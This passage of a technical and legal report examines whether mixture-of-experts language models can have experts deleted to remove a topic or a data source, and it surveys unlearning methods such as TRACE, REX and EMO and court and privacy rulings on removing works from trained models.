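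The program can instead calculate the shares fᵢ over both GPUs. If the court opinion uses experts 3 and 4, each expert receives a quarter of all the tokens. The medical paper's penalty is then 4 × (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 1, although the paper still uses only two experts. Qwen 3 uses this global version, according to *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026).

DeepSeek relies mainly on another method for balancing expert use, described in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). The router adds a bias to each expert's score when it picks experts. After each training step, the bias rises slightly for experts that received fewer tokens than average and falls for those that received more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an additional small penalty on very uneven use within a single sequence, which discourages the router from sending a document to only a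 few experts. In DeepSeek-V4's first several layers, a fixed formula picks the experts from the token's ID alone. The token "virus" therefore goes to the same experts in a medical paper as in an article about computer security, so no expert in those layers can be specific to a topic.

Developers can probably change how they balance the load across experts without hurting performance much. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion parameters. Adding experts kept improving the models at the same compute per token, and a wide range of balancing settings gave similar results. A balancing method that lets text on the same topic go to the same experts might therefore reduce performance only slightly.

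### What ordinary experts specialize in

Researchers disagree about what the experts in an ordinary MoE model learn. Some find that the router responds mainly to individual words. Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and grouped the tokens by the experts the router preferred for them. In an ordinary model, the groups included prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Ai2's *EMO* (2026) gives the example of a health article whose most common group is "Possessives & Definite Articles", a group found in any text that uses "the" or "your". The ordinary model apparently used global balancing, so global balancing alone doesn't produce topic experts.

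*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about how readable experts are. The researchers tested whether a simple classifier could recognize 58 concepts from the activity of a few neurons in each of 12 models. In MoE models, a single neuron was often enough, while dense models tended to need several. The difference was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts for each token. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the researchers picked the best expert for each concept, and an MoE model has many more experts to choose from than a dense model has layers.

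They then had a language model describe hundreds of experts, based on the text where each had the most effect. The descriptions were of narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize neither in broad domains like biology nor in single words. Such experts are easy to understand but of no use for removing a topic, because deleting the bracket-closing expert, for example, would damage LaTeX papers on both virology and economics.

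Topic does affect which individual neurons contribute most. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every neuron in six models by how much it contributed to its layer's output on a given kind of text, such as medicine, mathematics or code. They compared the top 6.25% of neurons for different samples. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Randomly chosen sets would share about 6%.

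These neurons are concentrated in some experts, but those experts also contain neurons that are important for other kinds of text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 21 of the 128 experts in a layer held 83% of the neurons that were important for one kind of text and no other. The study used nine kinds of text. If each is concentrated in about 16% of the experts, the shares add up to 146%, so some experts must serve more than one kind. In all six models, more than 60% of the top neurons for one kind of text were also top neurons for another. Deleting the experts most associated with medicine would therefore also delete many neurons that are important for other kinds of text.

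### Switching off groups of experts

Salomone and colleagues tested this on Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters. For each of six subjects or languages, they chose the 16 experts that the router favoured most compared with other text, before switching any off. A group counted as a separate module if switching it off harmed its own subject or language more than switching off 16 random experts did, and if the largest harm elsewhere was at most a third of the harm to its own subject or language. The table shows the rise in loss per token.

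| Group switched off | Rise on its own text | Level to beat, from random groups | Largest rise elsewhere | Passed with allowance for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No |
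| General knowledge | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | No |

Only Arabic passed the test. Switching off its group of experts raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, so a router that responds to words can easily separate it from other text. The researchers didn't test biology, which shares most of its words with other English text.

Removing the code group of experts made the model worse at predicting code, but it still solved as many of 60 short programming problems as before. A rise in loss alone can therefore be a misleading sign of reduced programming ability, though the test was too small to rule out a modest decline.

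The results may differ between models. Salomone and colleagues found that the experts Qwen3-30B-A3B favoured for different languages overlapped much more with one another than with those it favoured for other tasks. In Command A+ the difference was slight. Qwen 3's global balancing may partly explain this, though the models differ in many other ways.

A further difficulty is that experts can stand in for one another. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed up to seven of the eight experts processing a token in OLMoE, a small open model, one layer at a time. This raised the average loss by less than 0.083 in the early and middle layers they tested, but by 0.431 in the last layer. Removing experts from every layer would do more harm. They also found that common usage statistics, such as how often the router picks an expert, did not reliably predict which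 removal would affect a token most, so a developer can't safely rely on these statistics alone to choose which experts to delete.

### Unlearning one expert or several

Researchers have also tried to make models unlearn a topic by retraining only the experts most involved in it. *SEUF* (2024) reports that changing a single expert worked better than changing several. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They found that text on dangerous biology and cybersecurity activated many experts. They compared SEUF with their own method, TRACE, which changes all the experts that this text activates unusually often. TRACE also gives extra weight to ordinary text that passes through those experts, to preserve the experts' other knowledge.

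On Qwen1.5-MoE, both methods lowered accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, to about 26–27%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on general exam questions fell from 59.5 to 49.2 with SEUF but only to 58.2 with TRACE. Changing the same several experts without the extra weighting gave 57.3, so most of TRACE's advantage didn't depend on the weighting. Xie and colleagues suggest that a method that changes only one expert has to alter it more drastically, because a single expert can't absorb enough of the change.

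*GRIP* (2026) describes how ordinary unlearning can make a model appear to forget by training the router to send questions away from the experts that hold the knowledge, while leaving those experts almost unchanged. Anyone with the weights can then force the router to use those experts again.

Jin and colleagues' method, REX, adds eight new experts to every layer of a finished MoE model instead of relying on the existing ones. The new experts are copies of those used more for hazardous text than for general text. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router. General text updates the original experts and runs without the new ones, so that the original experts gradually forget the hazardous material. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles internal representations, to what remains.

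The table shows the biology results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The last three rows show results after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which the researchers had removed life-science material.

| Version | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | General exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
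| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 82.0 |
| New experts deleted, RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8 | 78.7 |

Deletion alone removed only about a third of the original model's advantage over guessing. The rest was in the original experts, the attention layers and other shared parameters. But deletion made the later unlearning last longer, since fine-tuning brought the score back to only 63.0, compared with 78.8 without deletion.

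Jin and colleagues emphasize the 42.8 in the last row, but only the developer can get that result, because it requires the new experts during fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so 63.0 better indicates what that person could recover. Fine-tuning on biology would probably recover more.

### EMO: one pool of experts for each document

EMO, which researchers at Ai2 and the University of California, Berkeley, released in May 2026, changes how the router learns. It uses only the boundaries between documents, on the assumption that most of a document is about one topic. Branch-Train-MiX, by contrast, requires labelled data because it starts from domains that the developer chooses.

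For each training document, the router computes its usual expert probabilities for each token. The program averages them over the document and puts the d experts with the highest averages into a pool. The router then selects experts for every token in the document only from that pool.

In this example, a layer has four experts, the pool holds two and each token uses one.

| Token | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Free choice | Choice from the pool |
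|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | C | A |
| virus | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | A | A |
| replicates | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | A | A |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.08 | | |

Experts A and B form the pool. An ordinary router would send "the" to expert C, along with every other "the". EMO sends it to A, with a rescaled weight of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.67. Expert A therefore learns to process whole sentences about viruses, including their ordinary words, which makes it more useful when the other experts are removed.

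Balancing expert use on each GPU separately would push each document toward all the experts instead of its own pool. Wang and colleagues found that this made training unstable, so they calculated each expert's share of use across many GPUs. Each document can then keep to its pool while different documents use different experts.

They also chose the pool size at random for each document, from eight experts to all 127 available to the router. In shorter trial runs, a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 scored 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts but only 33.6 with all experts. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all experts.

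The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, uses 1 billion of them per token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Wang and colleagues compared it with an ordinary MoE model that had the same architecture and training data.

| Model, all experts available | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five question-answering tests | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Primary-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MoE | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
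| EMO | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |

EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the ordinary model on everything except MMLU, though the EMO paper describes the two as matching. In the shorter runs, on 130 billion tokens, the ordinary model also scored higher on all but MMLU, so EMO probably makes the full model slightly worse.

For each subject, the researchers then ranked the experts by how much the router used them on sample questions and kept only the top ones in every layer. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 point and the ordinary model about 10. With 12.5%, they lost about 3 and 15 points. A single sample question with a few worked examples was enough to choose a good set.

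These models are weak and the tests are hard, so small drops in score understate the loss. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, EMO fell from 42.8% to 39.9% when it kept only 12.5% of its experts. It lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing.

EMO's router also chose much more distinct experts for different topics than the ordinary model's router did, though mainly in the later layers. When Wang and colleagues grouped EMO's tokens by the same method they had used for the ordinary model, the groups included health, news reporting and US politics.

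Some of this benefit can be added to a finished model without retraining it from scratch. The researchers took an ordinary MoE model already trained on 1 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion tokens with document pools. With 25% of its experts, it scored 38.8 on MMLU, compared with 41.4 for EMO.

### Keeping biology and removing biology

EMO's results show that a small group of experts can be enough for a subject, but not that deleting the group would remove the subject from the rest of the model.

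Suppose that biology papers and medical guides both explain how influenza viruses enter cells, and that the biology and medicine experts both learn it. A model with only the biology experts can explain the process, but so can a model with every expert except the biology ones, because it still has the medicine experts. In this example, a test that keeps only the biology experts gives a perfect result, even though deleting them would not remove the knowledge from the full model.

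EMO's training makes such duplication likely. Pool sizes are spread evenly between 8 and 127, so just over half of the documents have pools containing more than half of the experts. Training on a biology paper with a large pool can therefore update many experts outside the core biology group. It also updates the attention layers and the one expert that runs for every token, all of which remain after any deletion.

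Some evidence suggests that knowledge in EMO is more localized than this. When Wang and colleagues kept randomly chosen experts instead of the most used ones, scores fell quickly toward chance as they kept fewer. But deleting the quarter of experts that are best for biology leaves the other three-quarters, which together make a much stronger model than a random quarter.

The experts kept to make a biology model are a poor choice of experts to delete when removing biology. Ranking experts by their use on biology text will also select those that process ordinary English, which a biology model needs, and deleting them would damage performance on every subject. A better starting point would be the method Jin and colleagues used to choose which experts to copy, which subtracts an expert's use on general text from its use on hazardous text.

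Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off EMO's experts for gambling or adult content in products for children, or restrict access to biomedical knowledge. They didn't test this, and nobody appears to have published a removal test of EMO since. Such a test would compare deleting the experts specific to biology with deleting the same number at random. It would also need an EMO model trained without biology text for comparison, like the models that Gururangan and colleagues trained without one dataset to test DEMix. A relearning test would then show how easily the model regained the knowledge.

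Outside researchers could make the comparison with random deletion now, because Ai2 has released the EMO model, the ordinary model and the training code. The retrained reference would take more work, but a version trained on 130 billion tokens would need only about an eighth as much data as the main model.

Even a good result would not help a publisher whose licence had expired, because EMO does not tie experts to particular owners or sources. As with grouping documents by vocabulary, the newspaper's articles would probably share experts with other publishers' text on the same topics.

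## What licences, courts and privacy law require developers to remove

FlexOlmo would suit the newspaper better than EMO because it divides its experts by data owner. But a developer needs a removable expert only if someone can force it to remove the newspaper's articles from a trained model. That is a bigger demand than deleting the stored files or stopping the model from reproducing the articles.

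*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the effect of training data on a model's parameters from suppression, which makes unwanted output less likely. One way to suppress output is to filter each answer before the user sees it. This leaves the data's effect in the parameters, so it probably wouldn't satisfy a law that calls for removal.

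Removing a data source doesn't guarantee that a model will stop producing material similar to it. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Some were personal photographs that showed Mickey Mouse, and the model can draw a Mickey that a court might judge too similar to Disney's. Deleting an expert trained on Disney's own films would likewise not remove what other experts had learned about Mickey from other sources.

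Bogen and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that methods for exact removal weren't yet widely usable for generative models. FlexOlmo, released seven months later, weakens that point, but it can't help a developer who faces a legal demand about an existing model built without removable experts.

### When a licence ends

The newspaper's three-year licence has a real counterpart. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI made a three-year deal in December 2023 to use the work of the German publisher Axel Springer. If the term began immediately, it ends in December 2026. The companies haven't disclosed the price or published the contract, so outsiders can't tell what it requires OpenAI to do with models already trained on the articles.

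Other publishers disclose even less. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) ends with a notice that Axios has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, mostly to expand local coverage. The notice doesn't include the agreement's price, its duration or any terms for trained models.

If a contract has no clause about trained models, the publisher has to rely on copyright law. The developer can't make new copies under an expired licence, but it may be free to keep running the model it has already trained, especially if a court decides that training never needed permission.

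Exact removal is also easiest to require in a contract, because the two sides can define it themselves. They could agree that the developer will train the archive's expert with all other parameters frozen and delete it at the end of the term. An auditor could then compare the remaining weights with a copy saved before that training began, and check the training records for other uses of the articles. With approximate removal, the contract would have to name a test and a passing score, and the publisher would have to trust the test to detect any remaining influence of the articles.

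### Bartz v. Anthropic: money and deleted files

The largest copyright settlement in US history did not require Anthropic to change its models. Authors had sued the company over books it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The first judge in the case treated training on books as transformative, which favours fair use (the US rule that allows some copying without permission), but held that downloading pirated copies was not fair use.

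A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Anthropic must pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries, along with any copies made from them. Several objectors have since appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

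The settlement does not require Anthropic to remove anything from a model. According to the Authors Guild, Anthropic said that neither collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If so, those models contained nothing to remove, and an expert for the pirated books would have had no use.

Anthropic did not buy a licence either. The settlement covers only past acts, gives no permission for future training, and leaves authors free to sue over what the models produce, according to the authors' lawyers in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). An author could therefore still ask a court to order removal in a later case about a model that did train on their book.

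### The New York Times asks for destruction

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026), it asks the court to order the destruction of all GPT or other language models and training sets "that incorporate Times Works". The Times dropped two claims in June 2026 but kept this request. US copyright law lets courts order the destruction of infringing material.

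Judge Sidney Stein has yet to decide whether the training infringed copyright. In September 2026, the parties asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Axios expected Stein to decide within months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the case was still waiting for the summary judgment ruling on 2 November, and that the news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. The US government supports OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably isn't.

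If Stein finds that training was fair use, the Times would have little basis for seeking the models' destruction. Even if the Times wins, Stein could award money without ordering the models destroyed.

Suppose a future OpenAI model had a separate expert for Times articles. After exact removal, OpenAI would have a good argument that the model no longer incorporated the articles, but after approximate removal, the two sides would have to argue about how much of the articles remained. Switching the expert off without deleting it would be a poor answer to a demand for destruction, since OpenAI could switch it on again.

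Copies of the articles on other sites would weaken even the first argument. The Times alleges that OpenAI took its articles from its websites and from datasets that other organizations had assembled. In a brief summarized in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI answers that it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains. Such a filter misses reposted articles, and so would an expert trained on everything from the Times's own domains.

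OpenAI also says that its expert witness found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000. This is useful evidence about ordinary use, but most users never ask for a news article. The rate could be much higher when someone deliberately tries to extract the text, as in FlexOlmo's extraction test.

### A removable expert as evidence

Separate experts might be useful in court even if nobody orders their removal. To prove infringement, an author has to show that the output was copied from their work. A developer could switch off the expert trained on that work, show that the model still produces the disputed passage, and argue that the passage must have come from another source.

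Bogen and colleagues consider the same argument for a model retrained without the work and call it "tempting but incorrect", because the training data may still contain other copies or adaptations of the work. The author's opposite argument, that the passage disappears without the work, also has a weakness, because even two models trained on the same data can give different answers.

In FlexOlmo with an untuned router, deleting an expert leaves all the other weights unchanged. If both versions of the model use the same random choices when generating text, any difference in the output comes from the deletion. This comparison would help the author's argument more than the developer's, because a passage that the model still generates after the deletion could come from a copy of the author's book in the public training data.

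### Munich and London on copies inside a model

Any remedy that covers more than the training files depends partly on whether the trained model is a copy of the works it was trained on. Courts in London and Munich gave contrasting answers a week apart in November 2025.

The Munich case concerned song lyrics by nine German authors. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, showed that ChatGPT repeated large parts of the lyrics when given simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court concluded that the underlying models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, even though they were stored as probability values spread over the parameters, and that this made the models infringing copies. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court accepted that the German exception for text and data mining covers the copying needed to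 build a training set, but held that it does not cover memorization in the model.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The judges recognized that a developer can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but still required OpenAI to comply. The case was still under appeal in August 2026.

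In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court judge found that the model's weights are the product of patterns learned in training, and that "they do not store an infringing copy". This conflicts less with the Munich ruling than it seems to, because Getty hadn't argued that the model stored its photographs. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its rights there. Getty had dropped its main claim about training after accepting that it had no evidence of training in the UK.

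Both findings can be right about the technology, because a model may memorize a famous song's lyrics that appear on many websites yet keep no recoverable trace of one photograph among a huge number.

Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the appeal as pending.

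### An order to take songs out of the parameters

The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company with an AI music generator. It ordered Suno to stop copying six songs for training in the United States, storing them inside the model "as parameters or other data structures" (in the words of PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*), offering that model in Germany, and distributing arrangements of the songs. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

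This is the closest any of these cases has come to requiring a developer to remove particular works from a trained model. Suno can appeal, but GEMA can seek provisional enforcement of the four orders in the meantime if it puts up €150,000 as security for each.

A filter on Suno's output might prevent further arrangements, but it wouldn't stop the storage. Switching off an expert wouldn't stop it either. If the songs are in the expert's weights, they stay there while the expert is idle, so Suno would have to delete those weights from its German servers. The simplest way of removing an article from NULLs would fail for the same reason.

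The order against OpenAI concerns storage in Germany, so a developer with separate experts could perhaps leave the lyrics expert off its German servers and keep using it elsewhere. The developer of an ordinary model doesn't have that option. Taylor Wessing (2026) suggests that location could also matter in the UK. Only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings the weights into the country, so the version that runs on foreign servers might not infringe even if Getty won its appeal. The Suno order would be harder to satisfy this way because it also covers the copying in the United States, which the court found was not fair use under American law.

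### How the courts' reasoning bears on exact removal

The Munich judges inferred memorization from the model's behaviour. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered a song's lyrics, title and style, with no instructions about melody or rhythm, and compared the results with the original. They needed four attempts for one song and 176 for another, "Atemlos durch die Nacht".

Under this approach, approximate removal might be enough if the songs stopped coming out. The test would have to be thorough, though. If a song emerges once in 176 attempts on average, the chance that ten attempts all miss it is

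(175/176)¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

A developer would need about 526 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Each song would need its own series of attempts, and a different kind of prompt might work better.

Exact removal would spare the developer this testing, but only if no other source contained the songs. That condition is hard to meet for lyrics, because the words of the songwriters GEMA represents reach the training data through fan pages, lyrics sites and news stories. A developer who had given each website its own expert would have no single expert for GEMA's lyrics. The developer would have to either find all the lyrics and put them under one label before training, or delete many experts to remove a few songs.

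Exact removal would be more valuable if Getty wins its argument on appeal that weights can infringe because of how they were made. The main issue would then be the weights' training history, regardless of what the model can now reproduce. Only exact removal would leave no weights trained on Getty's photographs. Stability would also have to delete the expert from the downloadable file, because an expert that users could switch back on would still enter the country with the rest of the model.

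In the Suno case, the court also held that if developers can't prevent memorization with current technology, the text and data mining exception doesn't cover training on copyrighted works. The judges added that not all models memorize their training data. A developer could argue that it prevented memorization in its released model by confining any memorized works to experts that it deleted before release. That argument might help with the released weights, but the developer would still have copied the works to train the experts.

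### Erasing one person's data

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals, but not publishers, the right to demand that a company erase their personal data, with exceptions such as some research uses. Computer scientists often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues describe that as still open to debate.

The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, addressed part of the question in EDPB (2024), an opinion the Irish regulator requested. The board said that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Such a model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data, either directly or through queries. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*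 explains that if a developer makes a model anonymous, unlawful training need not make its later use unlawful.

The board's test depends on the chance of extraction, so approximate removal could pass it. A developer would need stronger evidence than the answers to a few non-adversarial prompts, and a relearning test would be relevant if an outsider could fine-tune the model. Exact removal of a labelled source would help with the data in that source, but it wouldn't make the whole model anonymous if the public training text contained other people's details.

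A person may also object to the training itself, because the company never had permission to use the data. Bogen and colleagues think that suppressing outputs might then be irrelevant. It also might not matter if the model could still infer something about the person from data that the developer had processed lawfully. Exact removal fits this kind of request well.

Personal data rarely comes in one labelled block. Someone's name may appear in news stories, forum posts and court records. In FlexOlmo, these could be spread over several owners' experts and the public model, which the developer can't correct without retraining. NULLs can switch off single documents, but it can permanently delete only a few dozen without serious losses. It can also be unclear whose data a family photograph or a group conversation is.

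A company that already sorts its data by user account could comply more easily, because many deletion laws apply to the data linked to an account. But it could not give every user a full-size expert. If it grouped users, it would have to retrain a group's expert whenever one member asked to have their data removed, as in SISA.

Businesses in California have 45 days to respond to a deletion request, which they can extend to 90. A developer that collected requests and retrained once per deadline would need about eight complete training runs a year, or four if it used every extension. Privacy laws often make exceptions where deletion would take disproportionate effort. A developer that could remove data exactly and with little computation would find it harder to claim such an exception than one that had to retrain the whole model.

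Regulators may accept less than removal. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that Google had to hide certain links when people in the EU searched for a person's name, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. If regulators treated language models the same way, a good output filter would be enough. Bogen and colleagues leave policymakers to decide whether approximate removal is an acceptable substitute for exact removal.

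### When a regulator orders the model deleted

Regulators can also act without a request from the person concerned. According to privacy lawyer Kagan's summary of the European board's opinion, they can fine a company, temporarily limit its processing, or order it to erase the data of certain people or the unlawful part of a dataset. In a serious case, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if that is proportionate.

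Removable experts could make the most difference to whether a remedy is proportionate. Suppose a hospital gave a developer patient records unlawfully, and the developer trained an ordinary model on them along with a trillion tokens of other text. The regulator would have to choose between ordering the deletion of the whole model and leaving the records' effect in place. If the developer had used the records to train only one expert, the regulator could order it to delete only that expert.

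The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos, and to delete photos it had kept after users closed their accounts. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because it makes the company give up what it gained from misusing the data.

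Exact removal serves that purpose better than approximate removal. After approximate removal, a developer that had obtained its data unlawfully could keep part of the benefit, much as the DEMix model stayed better at medical papers after losing its medical expert. Exact deletion from FlexOlmo would leave no such benefit in the weights, but the developer might already have earned money with the expert or used its output to train another model. A regulator might want the developer to give up those gains too.

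### Opt-outs and models that already exist

In the EU, website owners can object before training starts. The text and data mining exception lets developers copy works to which they have lawful access, unless the owner has reserved the right. Owners often do this with a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. In the Suno case, the Munich court accepted YouTube's file as a valid machine-readable reservation.

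The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting these reservations. The Munich judges pointed out that following the Act's code of practice does not amount to complying with copyright law.

A reservation takes effect when a crawler visits the page. If a newspaper adds one today, compliant crawlers will skip its articles from then on, but a model already trained on them does not change. A developer's duty to have a policy seems a weak basis for demanding changes to that model. The newspaper would have a better case under copyright law if the developer had ignored a reservation already in place, but it would then have to deal with the disagreement between the Munich and London courts over what a model contains.

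A removable expert would be useful when a newspaper opts out after a model has been trained on its articles. If the opt-out comes before training, the developer can leave the articles out of the training set. Ai2 voluntarily lets FlexOlmo's contributors deactivate their data at any time. With an ordinary model, the newspaper would usually have to wait for the developer to train a new one.

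## Whether frontier developers have reason to adopt removable modules

No law clearly requires a developer to build a model with removable experts. Frontier developers, the companies that train the largest and most capable models, will therefore adopt them only if they expect to benefit. The argument that they would has four steps:

1. Data owners would license more text, or charge less for it, if they could withdraw it later or never had to hand it over.
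2. The largest models already have experts and routers, so developers have most of the parts they need.
3. Better licences would therefore be worth more than it costs to keep the sources apart.
4. A developer that had built such a model for licensing could also use the design to remove dangerous knowledge, even if safety alone would not have justified the expense.

### No known use in a frontier model

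No frontier developer appears to have announced a commercial model with a separate expert for each data source. Companies disclose little about how they build their models, so one may exist. But a developer that could let publishers cleanly withdraw their data would have good reason to advertise it.

Anthropic supplied computing power for GRAM's scaling experiments, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, Anthropic writes that it has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It also hasn't tested the method at the scale of its largest models.

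Performance may be the main obstacle to adoption. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues on safety grounds for gradient routing, the technique behind GRAM. One reader replied that frontier developers would probably choose based on performance, and that gradient routing performs slightly worse than filtering.

### Publishers already license without a way out

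Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo with expiring data rights in mind, and Ai2 (2025) quotes its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, as saying that owners could opt out "without any major damage". That option would appeal to an owner who is nervous about licensing, but there is little sign that large publishers are holding back from licensing because they lack it.

Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Condé Nast is the latest publisher to sign a multi-year deal with Meta. An executive at another publisher, People Inc., called its Meta agreement a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Meta's partners have disclosed few details, and the terms Davies reports include nothing about removing text from a trained model.

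Publishers also sell AI companies the right to use articles when a model answers a question, as well as for training. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) summarizes a count by Rob Kelly, who once ran a content licensing business. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but Kelly now finds that training is the emphasis in only 40 to 50% of deals and that more of the money goes to use in answers. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) reports that Yahoo has joined a collective licence that pays publishers according to how an AI product uses their text in its answers. A publisher can leave such an arrangement by cutting off the supply of articles, without anyone having to change the model.

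Some developers still want to buy training rights. Google is reportedly seeking broader permission from publishers to train models on their content, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026). But nobody has published evidence that a publisher who refused a training licence would have accepted one with a right of withdrawal, or evidence of how large a discount it would have given.

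Owners whose works a model can reproduce from memory may have the most to gain. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter book so thoroughly that they could extract nearly all of it using only its opening words.

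### Developers train specialists apart, then blend them

An ordinary MoE model has experts and a router, but its experts are trained jointly with load balancing, so none belongs to a single data source. Post-training offers a closer parallel to removable modules, because frontier developers increasingly train several specialist models from a shared starting point and then combine them into one, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026).

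The usual tool is on-policy distillation. The combined model, called the student, writes its own response to a prompt. At each token, the program compares the student's probabilities with those of the specialist for that subject, called the teacher, and adjusts the student to reduce the difference:

difference = Σᵥ s(v) log [s(v) / t(v)]

Here s(v) and t(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v. If the student gives two possible tokens 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the difference is 0.51. The difference is zero when the student and the teacher give every token the same probability.

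*DeepSeek-V4* describes training one student model with more than ten specialist teachers. Their abilities end up in weights shared across all subjects, so the developer can't delete one specialist's contribution. DeepSeek chose this method because it largely avoids the performance loss from merging weights directly. The company already had separate specialists and combined them because that gave a better model, much as the Branch-Train-MiX team had done.

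A developer that kept its specialists could leave one out and repeat the distillation, but that would take more work than the same repair in BAR. In *Branch and Consolidate*, the developer would also have to redo the merge, because the student starts as a merger of all the specialists.

### Replacing the model or moving the text outside it

When a licence ends, the simplest response is to leave the source out of the next model. Frontier developers release new models so often that a three-year licence will outlast most of the models trained under it. But a new release may be an older base model with more post-training, which would still carry the source's influence. The publisher would then have to wait for a model pretrained from scratch.

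Another option is never to train on the licensed text. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on public-domain and permissively licensed text, and put riskier text in a database that the model consults as it writes. In the better-performing version, the database has an entry for each token of the stored text. The entry holds the model's internal vector for the words leading up to that token, along with the token itself. To predict the next word, the program finds the stored vectors closest to the current one and counts which tokens followed them. It then mixes the two predictions:

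p = λ × p(database) + (1 − λ) × p(model)

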